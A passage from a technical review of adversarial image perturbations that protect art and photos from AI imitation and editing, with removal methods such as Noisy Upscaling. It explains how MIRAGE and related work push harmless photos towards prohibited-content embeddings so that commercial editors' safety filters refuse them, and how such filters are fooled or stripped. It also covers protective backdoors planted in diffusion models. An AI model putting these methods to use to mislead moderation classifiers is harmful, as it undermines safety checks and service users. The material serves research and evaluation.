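BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effect, but its effect was the weakest to begin with, and its final score is only 10 points higher than AdvDM's. The Mist result is better evidence for the method: adding BlurGuard's blur to Mist raised the score after cleaning from 91 to 138. BlurGuard also scored highest after cleaning in tests of inpainting (163, against 134 for the next best method) and editing by instruction (138 against 124). Its perturbation was less visible than the others in the first experiment, with an LPIPS of 0.21 compared with 0.30 or more.

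The seven cleaning methods are general ones that don't exploit BlurGuard's region-by-region blurring of the noise. The researchers also didn't train a network on pairs of original and BlurGuard images, although LightShed's developers did the equivalent for other tools. BlurGuard's code is public, so others could train such a network.

Researchers also disagree about which patterns last longest. Chen and colleagues see promise in fine, high-frequency noise because HF-ADB's ripples often survived cleaning, and AntiPure also works through fine detail. BlurGuard moves the noise towards coarser patterns. Pleimling and colleagues support this approach because VINE, which hides its watermark in coarse patterns, resisted FLUX better than the other marks they tested. However, most of VINE's pattern lies near the edges of the picture, so a very slight crop removes it. The evidence for coarser patterns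 is somewhat better so far, because BlurGuard still disrupted edits after cleaning, while HF-ADB's ripples survived but gave no protection.

### Whether a larger budget helps

A larger budget leaves more of the perturbation after cleaning. In a variant of *BlurGuard* without the penalty on differences in power, FID after the most effective cleaning rose from 29 with a budget of 4/255 to 114 with a budget of 16/255. The protected images also became much less like the originals, with SSIM falling from 0.91 to 0.69. The full method reached an FID of 108 at 16/255 with an SSIM of 0.93, so shaping the noise gave nearly the same protection with far less visible change.

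The earlier formula for an ideal denoiser suggests why. Such a denoiser removes a fixed fraction of a small perturbation, so quadrupling the budget leaves four times as much behind. But the fraction depends heavily on the pattern. In the worked example, the share that remained was more than 170 times as large for a broad pattern as for a fine one. Broad patterns also give PGD less freedom to mislead the encoder, however, which would explain why BlurGuard was weaker before cleaning than PhotoGuard, which scored 202 with the same encoder objective.

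When cleaning removes most of a perturbation, the budget needed to compensate soon becomes impractical. If cleaning removes 90% of the change to each colour value, a perturbation of 16/255 is down to 1.6/255 when it reaches the editor. To have 4/255 left, the owner would need to start with 40/255, and volunteers could already spot most perturbations of 16/255 in a side-by-side test.

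## Studies in which people judge the images

An artist may notice faint noise in a protected painting and post it anyway. Similarity scores can't predict that decision or show whether a generated picture passes for the artist's own style. In surveys by the developers of Glaze, most artists accepted a slight change to their work and judged that it prevented imitation. In a later independent study, viewers only slightly preferred imitations of unprotected art to imitations of protected art that had gone through a simple cleaning step.

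Human and automated judgments can differ a lot. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DALL·E-mega, a weak open generator, on unprotected work by living artists and used CLIP to identify the genre of the results. CLIP placed only 6% of the imitations outside the artist's genre, but artists judged such imitations to be failures in 32% of their ratings. The difference is probably because CLIP can recognize a genre even when a picture is badly made.

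### How much distortion artists accept

The main Glaze survey had 1,156 participants, nearly all full-time or freelance professional artists. Each saw three random pairs of original and protected artworks and said whether they would post the protected version on their own website in place of the original. The table lists their answers alongside the ratings of how well the protection worked on Stable Diffusion. The budget is Glaze's limit on LPIPS.

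| Budget | Willing to post | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

Increasing the distortion from 0.05 to 0.2 adds less than 3 points to the success rating but lowers willingness by about 60 points. If the ratings are right, an artist has little reason to go beyond 0.05.

More surprisingly, a third of the artists would post work at a distortion level of 0.2, where anyone can see the change. Some said that losing their style to an imitator would be far worse. More than 80% said they already add watermarks or lower the resolution of what they post, so the images they would post otherwise are often degraded too.

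The sample probably leans towards people who are worried about imitation. Artists helping with the project, including the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against AI companies, passed the survey on to their colleagues. It is also easier to say you would accept visible changes than to post a portfolio with them. The averages also hide differences between kinds of art. The developers warn on the Glaze Project website that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so a cartoonist may have to accept more visible changes than a painter of dense landscapes.

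### How artists rated the protection

To test the protection, Shan and colleagues imitated 13 artists under 23 conditions. Four of the artists were still working and supplied private pieces that were not in the base models' training data, and the other nine were historical. A participant saw four original works and four imitations, then rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of ratings in the top two categories, "successful" and "very successful". A follow-up survey of 151 artists covered harder conditions.

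| Condition, budget 0.05 | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Imitator uses the encoder Glaze targeted | 93.3% |
| Commercial imitation service, unknown model | about 92% |
| Imitator uses a different encoder | over 90% |
| Imitator adds noise or compresses the art | over 87% |
| Imitator also denoises or upscales the results | over 85% |
| Only a quarter of the art is protected | 87.2% |

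The gap between 4.6% without Glaze and 93.3% with it is far too large to be explained by raters being polite to the tool's makers. But the scale mixes two outcomes, a picture in the wrong style and a bad picture. Shan and colleagues say that artists counted the protection as successful when the imitation was poor. Heavy compression makes an imitation worse whether or not the original was protected, and they report no ratings for unprotected art after the same processing. Some of the 87% may therefore reflect damage that the imitator caused.

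The last row is hard to reconcile with the Anti-DreamBooth experiments, in which a face was almost as recognizable when three of the four photographs were unprotected as when all four were. This may be because Glaze, like Nightshade, shifts all the protected images towards the same wrong target. Or artists may judge style more strictly than a face-recognition network matches faces. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

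### A direct comparison with imitations of unprotected art

A 2023 dispute over IMPRESS shaped the next study. Bochuan Cao and colleagues had published this cleaning method and said it removed Glaze's protection. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that IMPRESS had little effect for artists the base model didn't already know, that its evaluation used poor metrics, and that it harmed imitations of clean images.

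Hönig, Rando and colleagues designed their test in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) around those complaints. They used only human judges, and five of their ten artists were contemporary. They chose 18 works by each artist and protected them with Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255, or with Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting. Glaze's code is closed, so they couldn't set it to the same limit. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a standard public script and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "a castle in the jungle".

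They tried each protection without any countermeasure and with four:

- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to the protected art before training.
- DiffPure here uses SDXL, a latent model, instead of a pixel-space one.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then runs the art through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, which enlarges images. The upscaler's training included noisy images, so it can remove the added noise, and the visible perturbation goes with it. Upscaling alone mostly leaves the perturbation in place.
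- IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS and also changes how the fine-tuned model generates pictures, so it needs access to the model's weights.

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw samples of the artist's work and two generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. They chose the picture of higher quality and, separately, the one that better fitted the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so for each artist and method

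$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{votes for the picture from protected art}}{10\ \text{prompts}\times 5\ \text{judges}}$$

In a pilot study, the judges' answers were barely better than random. Hönig and colleagues then added a training session and kept only judges who got at least 80% of the control questions right.

### What a success rate of 50% means

At 50%, the judges as a group have no preference, and the protection makes no difference to the imitation. At 0%, they always prefer the imitation of unprotected art.

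The rate comes from a forced choice between two pictures, so it doesn't measure how many imitations would fool someone. In a separate check, judges rated the imitations of unprotected art as successful a little over 70% of the time. When the imitation of unprotected art is poor, a rate of 50% can mean that both pictures failed equally. A low rate can also reflect only a small difference, because a forced choice magnifies it. If all five judges reject a picture for the same slight blemish, the rate is 0%, even if a customer would have been happy with the picture.

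Chance could also easily shift one artist's rate by 14 points in either direction, since the rate comes from 50 votes. The error could be larger because groups of five votes concern the same pair, so the votes may not be independent. If they were, an average over all ten artists could be off by about 4 points.

### Results by protection

Each cell gives the success rate for quality, then for style.

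| Countermeasure | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze 1.1.1 | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 22% | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% |
| Gaussian noising | 21% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% |
| DiffPure | 27% / 31% | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32% / 29% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 45% / 44% | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% |
| Best of the four | 57% / 52% | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% |

All three protections clearly work when the imitator does nothing to counter them, and they affect the quality of the imitations more than the style. Noisy Upscaling removes most of the effect. Hönig and colleagues call the best imitations of protected art indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art. That is slightly too strong for any single method. All six averages for Noisy Upscaling are below 50%, so imitations of protected art still seem to be at a small disadvantage.

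The last row needs a different benchmark because it uses, for each prompt, the countermeasure that the judges liked best. The same votes appear to both pick the winner and score it, in which case luck alone raises the result. If every vote for each of four methods had a 35% chance of going to the picture from protected art, the best of the four would score about 57% on average. An imitator can make four versions and keep the best, so the advantage is partly real, but a score above 50% here doesn't show that the imitations beat the unprotected baseline on merit.

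Glaze did much worse than its own evaluation implies, even when imitators used no countermeasure. In that evaluation, imitation failed in about 4% of unprotected cases and succeeded in about 6% of protected ones. Hönig and colleagues calculate from these rates that judges in their own study should prefer the protected version at most 10% of the time. The judges preferred it 22% of the time for quality and 31% for style.

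The fine-tuning script probably explains part of the difference. The Glaze team supplied a script that used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. In the examples shown, that script imitated even unprotected art less well. The two versions share an encoder, so the perturbation should have moved the latents just as far in both. A protection that depends on the fine-tuning script is fragile, because an artist can't choose which script an imitator will run.

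### Results by artist

These rates are averages of the quality and style results. Hönig and colleagues keep the contemporary artists anonymous here.

| Artist | Glaze, no countermeasure | Glaze, Noisy Upscaling | Mist, Noisy Upscaling | Anti-DreamBooth, Noisy Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary 1 | 8% | 21% | 17% | 30% |
| Contemporary 2 | 24% | 44% | 56% | 49% |
| Contemporary 3 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 41% |
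| Contemporary 4 | 39% | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| Contemporary 5 | 15% | 36% | 54% | 57% |
| Albrecht Dürer | 12% | 32% | 44% | 43% |
| Alphonse Mucha | 44% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 34% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Edvard Munch | 39% | 43% | 35% | 46% |
| Edward Hopper | 32% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

The fourth contemporary artist has no measurable protection left after Noisy Upscaling, while the first still has a good deal with all three tools. Hönig and colleagues point out that the model imitated the first artist badly even from unprotected work, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two equally bad imitations should split the votes evenly. Either some of the perturbation survived or the cleaning removed details that matter in this artist's style.

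The objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to Noisy Upscaling, whose success rate across the three protections was similar for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). Before any cleaning, Glaze protected the contemporary artists better than the historical ones, with mimicry success rates of 21% and 32%. This fits the Glaze Project's warning that the tool is less effective for styles that base models already know, although five artists per group is a small sample.

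Artists cannot find out in advance which row of the table they resemble. Hönig and colleagues argue that this is why even a protection that works for some people gives everyone a false sense of security.

### Artists and online workers as judges

Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to judge the images, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools failing. A few agreed that the countermeasures had copied their styles, but they were too few for a statistical result.

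Online workers may miss things that a professional would see, but they are arguably the right judges of whether an imitation could take an artist's customers, because most customers aren't artists either. Several artists in the Glaze survey said they could find differences in unprotected imitations on close inspection but doubted that the public would. Neither panel can replace the other, and nobody has shown the same pictures to both.

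### Later versions of Glaze and Mist

Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out after the user study ended. Hönig and colleagues tried both on the work of Stas Voloshin, an artist with a cartoon-like style who let them publish the results. Glaze 2.0 made more visible changes than the earlier version, and Mist v2's changes were also visible. Noisy Upscaling still produced close imitations despite either protection.

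These checks consist of example pictures by one artist, without ratings. They show that the new versions can fail, but not how often. They also cover the kind of art that the Glaze team considers most vulnerable.

In its published reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It also argued that the method removes details of the style an imitator wants to copy along with the perturbation, because the added noise forces the upscaler to invent many of the pixels. According to the project, the loss is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while smooth, flat-coloured styles such as anime and cartoons are the easiest to clean.

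The team had first tested its own version of the upscaler. After receiving the original code, it acknowledged that this code gave better pictures, which weakens its earlier claims about lost quality. Hönig and colleagues had also checked for such losses by running unprotected works by six artists through Noisy Upscaling and asking judges to compare the results with the originals. The judges chose the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. The test used only two works per artist, so it could miss a serious loss in one kind of art, and the results weren't broken down by texture.

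The Glaze Project released Glaze 2.1 with what it called short-term tweaks against the attack. It says this version protects better than earlier ones, and supports the claim with sample images of a few kinds of art rather than a new survey. It also promised a stronger update later, but its *Glaze and Nightshade* page still offered version 2.1 in May 2026. In July 2026, the project's website listed only IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling as known attacks, although TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* describes LightShed as effective against Glaze too.

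### A guarantee or a deterrent

A new study could settle several of these disagreements by repeating the comparison with Glaze 2.1, choosing artists by how textured their work is, and showing the pictures to artists as well as online workers. That would show whether the newer version works and for which artists.

A study in which people judge the images wouldn't settle whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The Glaze Project compares Glaze to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful although attackers regularly get past them. It takes the message of Hönig and colleagues' paper to be that nobody should release a protection that might later fail. Hönig and colleagues don't go quite that far. They argue that a tool with this much publicity needs very strong evidence behind it, and that artists who trust a weak one may end up worse off than if they had gone without it and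 been cautious.

The comparison with a spam filter works for new art but not for art already posted. An updated filter mainly has to catch new messages, but an image posted with a weak perturbation stays poorly protected, because an imitator may already have a copy or find one in a web archive. The Glaze team expects artists to protect their images again and post the new versions, but this doesn't protect the copies already taken.

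The Glaze paper also relies on artists' new, protected work to dilute their older, unprotected work. Over 40% of the artists with work online expected to add more than 25% of their existing online total each year. But an imitator can fine-tune a model on about 20 pieces, and can choose ones that the artist posted before Glaze existed.

To deter imitators, the perturbation has to make imitation take more effort than it is worth. Hönig and colleagues needed 217 seconds to clean each image with Noisy Upscaling on a professional graphics card, or about 65 minutes for one artist's 18 works, compared with 40 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. The extra hour might put off a casual imitator who doesn't know that the art is protected, but it is unlikely to stop anyone who does know and wants that particular style. Newer tools for removing the perturbation may also give better results, as GPT Image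 1 did in Pleimling and colleagues' small test.

Whether Glaze helps an artist therefore depends on what they would do without it. Artists who have to post work to find clients lose only a little image quality by using it and may escape some imitators, but those who would otherwise keep their work offline take a real risk by relying on it. Both groups are large. About 95% of the artists in the Glaze survey posted work online, and 53% of those expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI imitation. The surveys didn't check whether people who installed Glaze went on to post more.

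## Tests on commercial image editors

Perturbations of 16/255 that ruin an open model's edits have little or no effect on the commercial editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. A different perturbation of the same size can make these services refuse to edit the photograph, and in June 2026 tests it did so for at least 88% of images on each service. The refusals come from a safety filter that the provider can change at any time, and someone who runs an open model at home can run it without a filter.

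### Why closed services are harder to mislead

PGD needs a model's weights to calculate a gradient, and these companies keep their weights private. They don't publish the architecture either, so the owner of a photograph can't choose an open model known to share a component with the service.

Trial and error would take thousands of queries per photograph. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the time and cost of a query on older versions of two services in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. An edit took 6 seconds and cost 3.9 cents on Gemini, and took 18 seconds and cost 1.1 cents on a small GPT-Image model. At those rates, 5,000 queries for one photograph would take about 8 hours and cost 195 dollars on Gemini, or 24 hours and 55 dollars on GPT-Image.

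A service answers each query with either a picture or a refusal, so the owner can't tell whether a change to the photograph brought it closer to being refused. The provider may also replace the model or the filter without notice, but the perturbation in a photograph already posted stays the same.

### Perturbations computed on an open model

Nasery and colleagues tested whether existing protections carry over to commercial editors. They computed perturbations on FLUX.2 Klein, an open editor with 4 billion parameters, using the two PhotoGuard attacks, BlurGuard, and TDAE, a method designed to improve transfer. They then sent the protected images to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine.

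The test set had 100 varied images from an editing benchmark, each with its own instruction, and 48 photographs of people, all with the instruction to put the person in an office. The images were up to 1,024 pixels on a side, whereas earlier studies usually used 512 pixels.

| Perturbation at 16/255 | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
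| PhotoGuard, encoder | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Search against OpenAI's public moderation tool | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The first four rows give the share of edits that a Gemini model judged to have failed, and the last two give the share of requests that the service refused.

Even the low figures in the first four rows probably overstate the protection. On the benchmark images, an edit counted as failed if it missed any part of the instruction, changed something else, altered the subject or lost quality. Image editors make such mistakes on ordinary photographs too. Nasery and colleagues give no failure rate for unprotected images, so the perturbations may have had no effect.

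The perturbations visibly degraded edits on FLUX itself, though Nasery and colleagues show this only with examples. In *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), PhotoGuard's encoder attack at 16/255 lowered a larger FLUX.2 model's share of successful edits from 79% to 10% on one benchmark.

Perturbations can also transfer between closely related models. Grebe and colleagues computed the perturbation for VETO, a protection method, on a compressed version of the larger FLUX.2 model, with a budget of only 4/255. On FLUX.2 Klein, 4% of edits to the protected images succeeded, compared with 70% for unprotected images. Protection therefore seems to fail on commercial services because they differ too much from the open models.

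A perturbation that fails to transfer to an editor can also leave the owner worse off. Unlike a classifier, an editor rebuilds the whole picture, and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* points out that this can remove the perturbation, giving the stranger a clean copy to edit with any other model.

### Aiming at the safety filter

MIRAGE targets the filter that enforces each service's usage policy, not the generator. Like the generator, the filter is private, but its task is close to classification, where perturbations transfer more easily.

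*Laundering AI Authority*, another 2026 paper, also provides evidence that such transfer works. It reports that perturbations computed on public CLIP models reliably misled commercial models that describe images, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Its attacks could also help prohibited images evade moderation, the reverse of what MIRAGE does.

Nasery and colleagues read the three companies' policies and collected examples of content that all of them prohibit. The main experiments used five images and three short texts representing sexually explicit content. Call this target set $\mathcal T$, and let $\Phi_i$ be one of $n$ open models that turn images or texts into vectors. The similarity between the perturbed image $\tilde x$ and the targets is

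$$s_i(\tilde x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal T}\cos\big(\Phi_i(\tilde x),\Phi_i(y)\big)$$

and PGD looks for the perturbation that maximizes the total over all the models:

$$\max_{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(\tilde x)$$

The photograph still looks harmless to a person, but its vectors move towards those of prohibited pictures. Most of the open models are related to CLIP. The others are DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model that rates how unsafe a picture is. For ShieldGemma 2, PGD raises that rating instead of the similarity to prohibited pictures.

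The search runs for 5,000 steps. At each step the program randomly crops, resizes, blurs, compresses or flips the picture, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. To save memory, it calculates gradients for only some of the models and estimates each of the other models' gradients from that model's two most recent ones. Protecting one 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image takes 15 minutes on a professional graphics card.

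Computing the perturbations against several models at once may be essential. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, computed similar perturbations against one open moderation model at a time. These worked on the targeted model for 76% to 86% of requests but on the other three models for less than 4%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' different image encoders.

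In the MIRAGE experiments, using eight models instead of four at 8/255 raised refusals from 77% to 90% on GPT-Image, from 58% to 69% on Gemini and from 52% to 75% on Grok. Nasery and colleagues didn't test MIRAGE with only one model, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from combining models and how much from commercial filters that happen to resemble CLIP.

### The whole picture and its parts

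Most of the open encoders accept only small images, typically 224 pixels on a side. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to that size merges about 21 pixels into one, so the gradient gives little information about how to change each of them. When PGD uses only the shrunken image, it protects the full-size version less well.

MIRAGE therefore combines a global view with local ones. The global view $\tilde x_G$ is the shrunken picture. The local views $\tilde x_L^{(j)}$ are 16 random patches, each 256 pixels on a side, cut from the picture at its original resolution. For each model, the similarity becomes

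$$s_i(\tilde x_G)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top-}k}s_i\big(\tilde x_L^{(j)}\big)$$

with $\lambda=0.25$ and $k=8$, so only the eight patches that best match the targets count. Nasery and colleagues measured the effect on the 48 photographs of people.

| Views used | Budget | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 8/255 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 16.7% |
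| Global and local | 8/255 | 89.6% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Global only | 16/255 | 75.0% | 93.8% | 31.2% |
| Global and local | 16/255 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On Grok, adding local views at 8/255 raised refusals from 17% to 75%, while doubling the distortion limit without them raised refusals to only 31%. Grok's filter may process images at a higher resolution or in pieces, but nobody outside xAI can check this.

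### Refusals at each budget

The full budget curve covers the same 48 photographs and comes from a version of MIRAGE that doesn't use OpenAI's public moderation tool to pick the best intermediate result. At 8/255, this version did slightly better than the one that uses the tool, by three photographs on Gemini and one on Grok.

| Service | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 7.1% | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
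| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok Imagine | 4.8% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 100.0% |

Most of the increase on Gemini and Grok comes between 4/255 and 8/255, whereas 4/255 already did considerable damage on open latent diffusion editors. The difference makes sense because an edit can become gradually worse, while a filter has a threshold and lets through a photograph just below it as if it had no perturbation.

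Even with 48 refusals out of 48, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Photographs of people may also be easier to protect than other images. The main results combine the 48 photographs of people with 100 other images. If both services refused all 48 photographs in that test too, Gemini refused about 83 of the other images and Grok about 91.

Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but also say that larger budgets leave visible artifacts. They don't say at which budget the artifacts appear, and they didn't ask people to look for them. The closest measurement comes from Shi and colleagues, whose similar perturbations had an LPIPS of 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. Those values are in the range of the protections compared earlier, some of which are plainly visible on smooth areas.

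If MIRAGE is about as visible as the perturbations in the earlier test with 26 volunteers, an owner who wants reliable refusals on all three services must accept noise that people can usually find by comparing the picture with the original. At 4/255 the noise would be much harder to see, but Gemini and Grok would still edit more than three quarters of the photographs.

### Why the target is sexual content

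The kind of prohibited content targeted affects refusals as much as the size of the perturbation does. When the target was graphic violence, a perturbation of 16/255 made GPT-Image refuse 73% of photographs, Gemini 27% and Grok 96%. At 8/255, Gemini refused only 2%.

Tests with unsafe pictures suggest why. Yang and colleagues uploaded 330 unperturbed images in 11 unsafe categories to older Gemini and GPT-Image editors. When the instruction was neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, Gemini refused 24% of requests and GPT-Image 22%. Sexual images were the clear exception, with Gemini refusing 76% of requests and GPT-Image 85%. Those two rates cover all instructions, a third of which asked for something harmful, so the rates for neutral edits were probably lower.

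The services thus refused MIRAGE's harmless photographs more often than they refused real explicit images in the other study. Differences between the versions tested may explain part of this gap. Another possible reason is that PGD pushes a photograph as far towards the prohibited category as the distortion budget allows, while a real explicit image may lie close to the category's boundary.

### Whether one refusal covers every prompt

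If a service refuses an image before it starts editing, the refusal should hold whatever instruction a stranger types. However, Nasery and colleagues tested only one instruction per image, so they infer this advantage from how they believe the filters work. The services also check finished pictures, and refusals at that stage could depend on the instruction. The reported rates include any such refusals.

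A filter may also analyze the picture and the instruction together, and Shi and colleagues tested open moderation models that do this. One older method optimizes the perturbation until the model outputs "unsafe" for a set of sample prompts. At 16/255, it succeeded 97% of the time with those prompts but only 69% of the time with new, realistic requests. Shi and colleagues' proposed method also moves the picture towards the features of many unsafe images, as MIRAGE does, and its success rate fell less, from 99% to 83%. Making the picture resemble prohibited content therefore makes the perturbation less dependent on the prompt, although about one in six new requests still got through.

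### Processing the photograph before the upload

Someone who receives a refusal can change the photograph and try again. Nasery and colleagues tried nine kinds of simple processing on the 48 photographs of people, all protected at 16/255. Blurring, compression, shrinking and a simulated screenshot left the refusal rate at 100% on all three services. The lowest protection rate was on GPT-Image, where 73% of the photographs (72% according to the paper's text, rather than its table) stayed protected after a square crop like those used for social network previews, combined with changes to contrast and sharpness.

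The search accounted for blurring, compression, resizing and cropping, but not changes to colour or contrast. This probably explains why greyscale conversion and contrast adjustment weakened the protection more than heavy compression did.

A stranger who can run open models has better ways to remove the protection. Cleaning the photographs with an open image model lowered refusals to 56% on GPT-Image, 65% on Gemini and 78% on Grok. Nasery and colleagues removed almost all the protection by using open embedding models to undo the photographs' resemblance to prohibited content. The paper's text reports refusals of 12.5% on Gemini and Grok, but its table lists 10.5% on Gemini, 6.2% on Grok and 8.3% on GPT-Image. This second method used fewer models and fewer steps than adding the protection did.

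The cleaning can damage the photograph, though. On GPT-Image, 48% of requests ended in a refusal or a picture in which the judge no longer recognized the person. This happened with only 15% of requests on Gemini and 12.5% on Grok, so the stranger would still get a usable fake from those two editors in most cases.

### Editors that have no filter

MIRAGE can't help when the editor has no filter. Yang and colleagues compared Alibaba's hosted Qwen image editor with the open model it is based on, which they ran locally. The hosted service blocked 12% of neutral edits of unsafe images and 62% of all requests with sexual images, while the local model blocked no requests.

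Grebe and colleagues make this objection to MIRAGE and designed VETO for people who run open editors. VETO makes the editor spread its attention over the whole photograph, so that it can't pick out the details it needs. At 4/255, it lowered the share of successful edits on FLUX.2 from 81% to 3%. The method in *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) makes the editor reproduce the photograph instead of changing it, and lowered the share of successful edits from 81% to 24% on average. Those experiments and the main VETO tests used open editors, so they don't show whether either method would work on a commercial service.

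An owner could try to protect a photograph from both commercial services and open models with one perturbation. Nasery and colleagues added PhotoGuard's objective for a FLUX model to MIRAGE's objective. In their examples, the commercial services refused to edit the photograph and FLUX produced degraded edits. The researchers give no success rates, and the owner would have to guess which open model a stranger will use.

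### Blocking edits that people want

The filter blocks the owner's edits as well as a stranger's, so anyone who protects a photograph with MIRAGE and later wants to brighten it on one of these services has to keep an unprotected copy. Websites with similar filters might also reject the protected photograph when its owner tries to post it, because the perturbation makes it resemble explicit material, though Nasery and colleagues didn't test this.

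Shi and colleagues treat the same effect as an attack on the service. In their scenario, someone spreads perturbed but harmless-looking landscapes or pet pictures. Other people upload the pictures with ordinary requests, the moderation model blocks them, and the service loses its users' trust. The attacker can also choose the category a picture is flagged under. In their tests, moderation models assigned 77% to 81% of perturbed images to the chosen category, such as violent crime or sexual content. These tests gave the attacker full access to each moderation model, which an attacker wouldn't have with a commercial service.

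It is uncertain whether providers will leave this weakness in place. Nasery and colleagues argue that providers will tolerate false refusals, because producing a harmful picture can hurt them far more than refusing a harmless request. Yet Yang and colleagues found that Gemini refused only 3.6% of harmless edits of ordinary photographs, and GPT-Image only 0.7%. Providers seem to keep false refusals rare when they can, and an attack that creates thousands of them would give providers a reason to retrain the filter. Retraining could remove the protection from every photograph already posted with such a perturbation at once.

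Filters also change for reasons nobody outside the company knows. Nasery and colleagues reran all their experiments on 10 June 2026 and report that MIRAGE's success on Grok fluctuated significantly between early and mid-June, but they don't say by how much. By October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) listed two GPT-Image-2.5 models alongside GPT-Image-2 in its results. No independent group appears to have repeated the MIRAGE tests on the June versions or the newer ones.

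## Experiments with models trained to respond to a small perturbation

A developer can make a faint perturbation far more effective by training the model to react to it. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026) tested a perturbation of 2/255, which had only a modest effect on edits by the ordinary Stable Diffusion 2.1. After researchers retrained part of the model, the same perturbation turned the edits into a meaningless pattern. The protection works only if developers take part and people who want to misuse a photo don't switch to an unmodified model.

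### A planted response instead of an accidental weakness

The idea goes back to the PhotoGuard paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Salman and colleagues acknowledged that their perturbations might not work on later models, so they proposed that developers train new models with backdoors that make them react to the perturbations already in use.

A backdoor is a response that a model is trained to give when its input contains a particular pattern. Researchers usually study backdoors as a threat. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, a hidden pattern makes an inpainting model return a picture of a hat whatever the prompt is. Salman and colleagues point out that when a backdoor is protective, the model's developer plants it and so has no reason to remove it.

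An ordinary perturbation relies on a pattern that a model's existing weights happen to process incorrectly. With a planted response, the developer chooses the pattern first and then trains the model to respond to it. The model then only has to detect the pattern, which may still be possible after processing has damaged part of it. A developer could also train the model on compressed and blurred copies, though neither of the two main experiments below did so.

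### How GuardDoor works

*GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses the model's reconstruction errors as the mark. When Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes a photograph, the result looks the same but contains slight errors in fine detail. The owner sends a photograph to the developer, who passes it through the original encoder and decoder once and returns the result for the owner to post. This takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for PhotoGuard.

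The developer also fine-tunes the encoder before releasing the model. Let $h(x)$ be the marked copy of a photograph $x$, $\mathcal E$ the encoder during fine-tuning and $\mathcal D$ the decoder, which stays fixed. The training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathcal D(\mathcal E(x))-x\rVert_2\;+\;0.5\,\lVert \mathcal E(h(x))-\mathcal E(x_{\text{black}})\rVert_2$$

The first term keeps the model working normally on unmarked pictures. The second makes the encoder treat a marked picture as a plain black image, so a stranger's edit of that picture comes out black or otherwise meaningless.

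Zeng and colleagues chose reconstruction errors partly because they differ from picture to picture. If every photograph carried the same pattern, someone could get a few images protected, work out the pattern and subtract it from other people's photographs. But the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) that adds the mark is public, so anyone could train a removal network like LightShed. The GuardDoor experiments don't include that attack.

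### GuardDoor after noise and compression

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 3,600 celebrity photographs and paintings and tested it on 400 others. PhotoGuard and EditShield had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran on the ordinary model. In each cell below, the first number is the PSNR between edits of the protected and unprotected image (lower is better), and the second is GPT-4o's protection score from 0 to 10 (higher is better).

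| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard | EditShield | GuardDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 dB / 5.6 | 18.3 dB / 6.1 | 10.2 dB / 10.0 |
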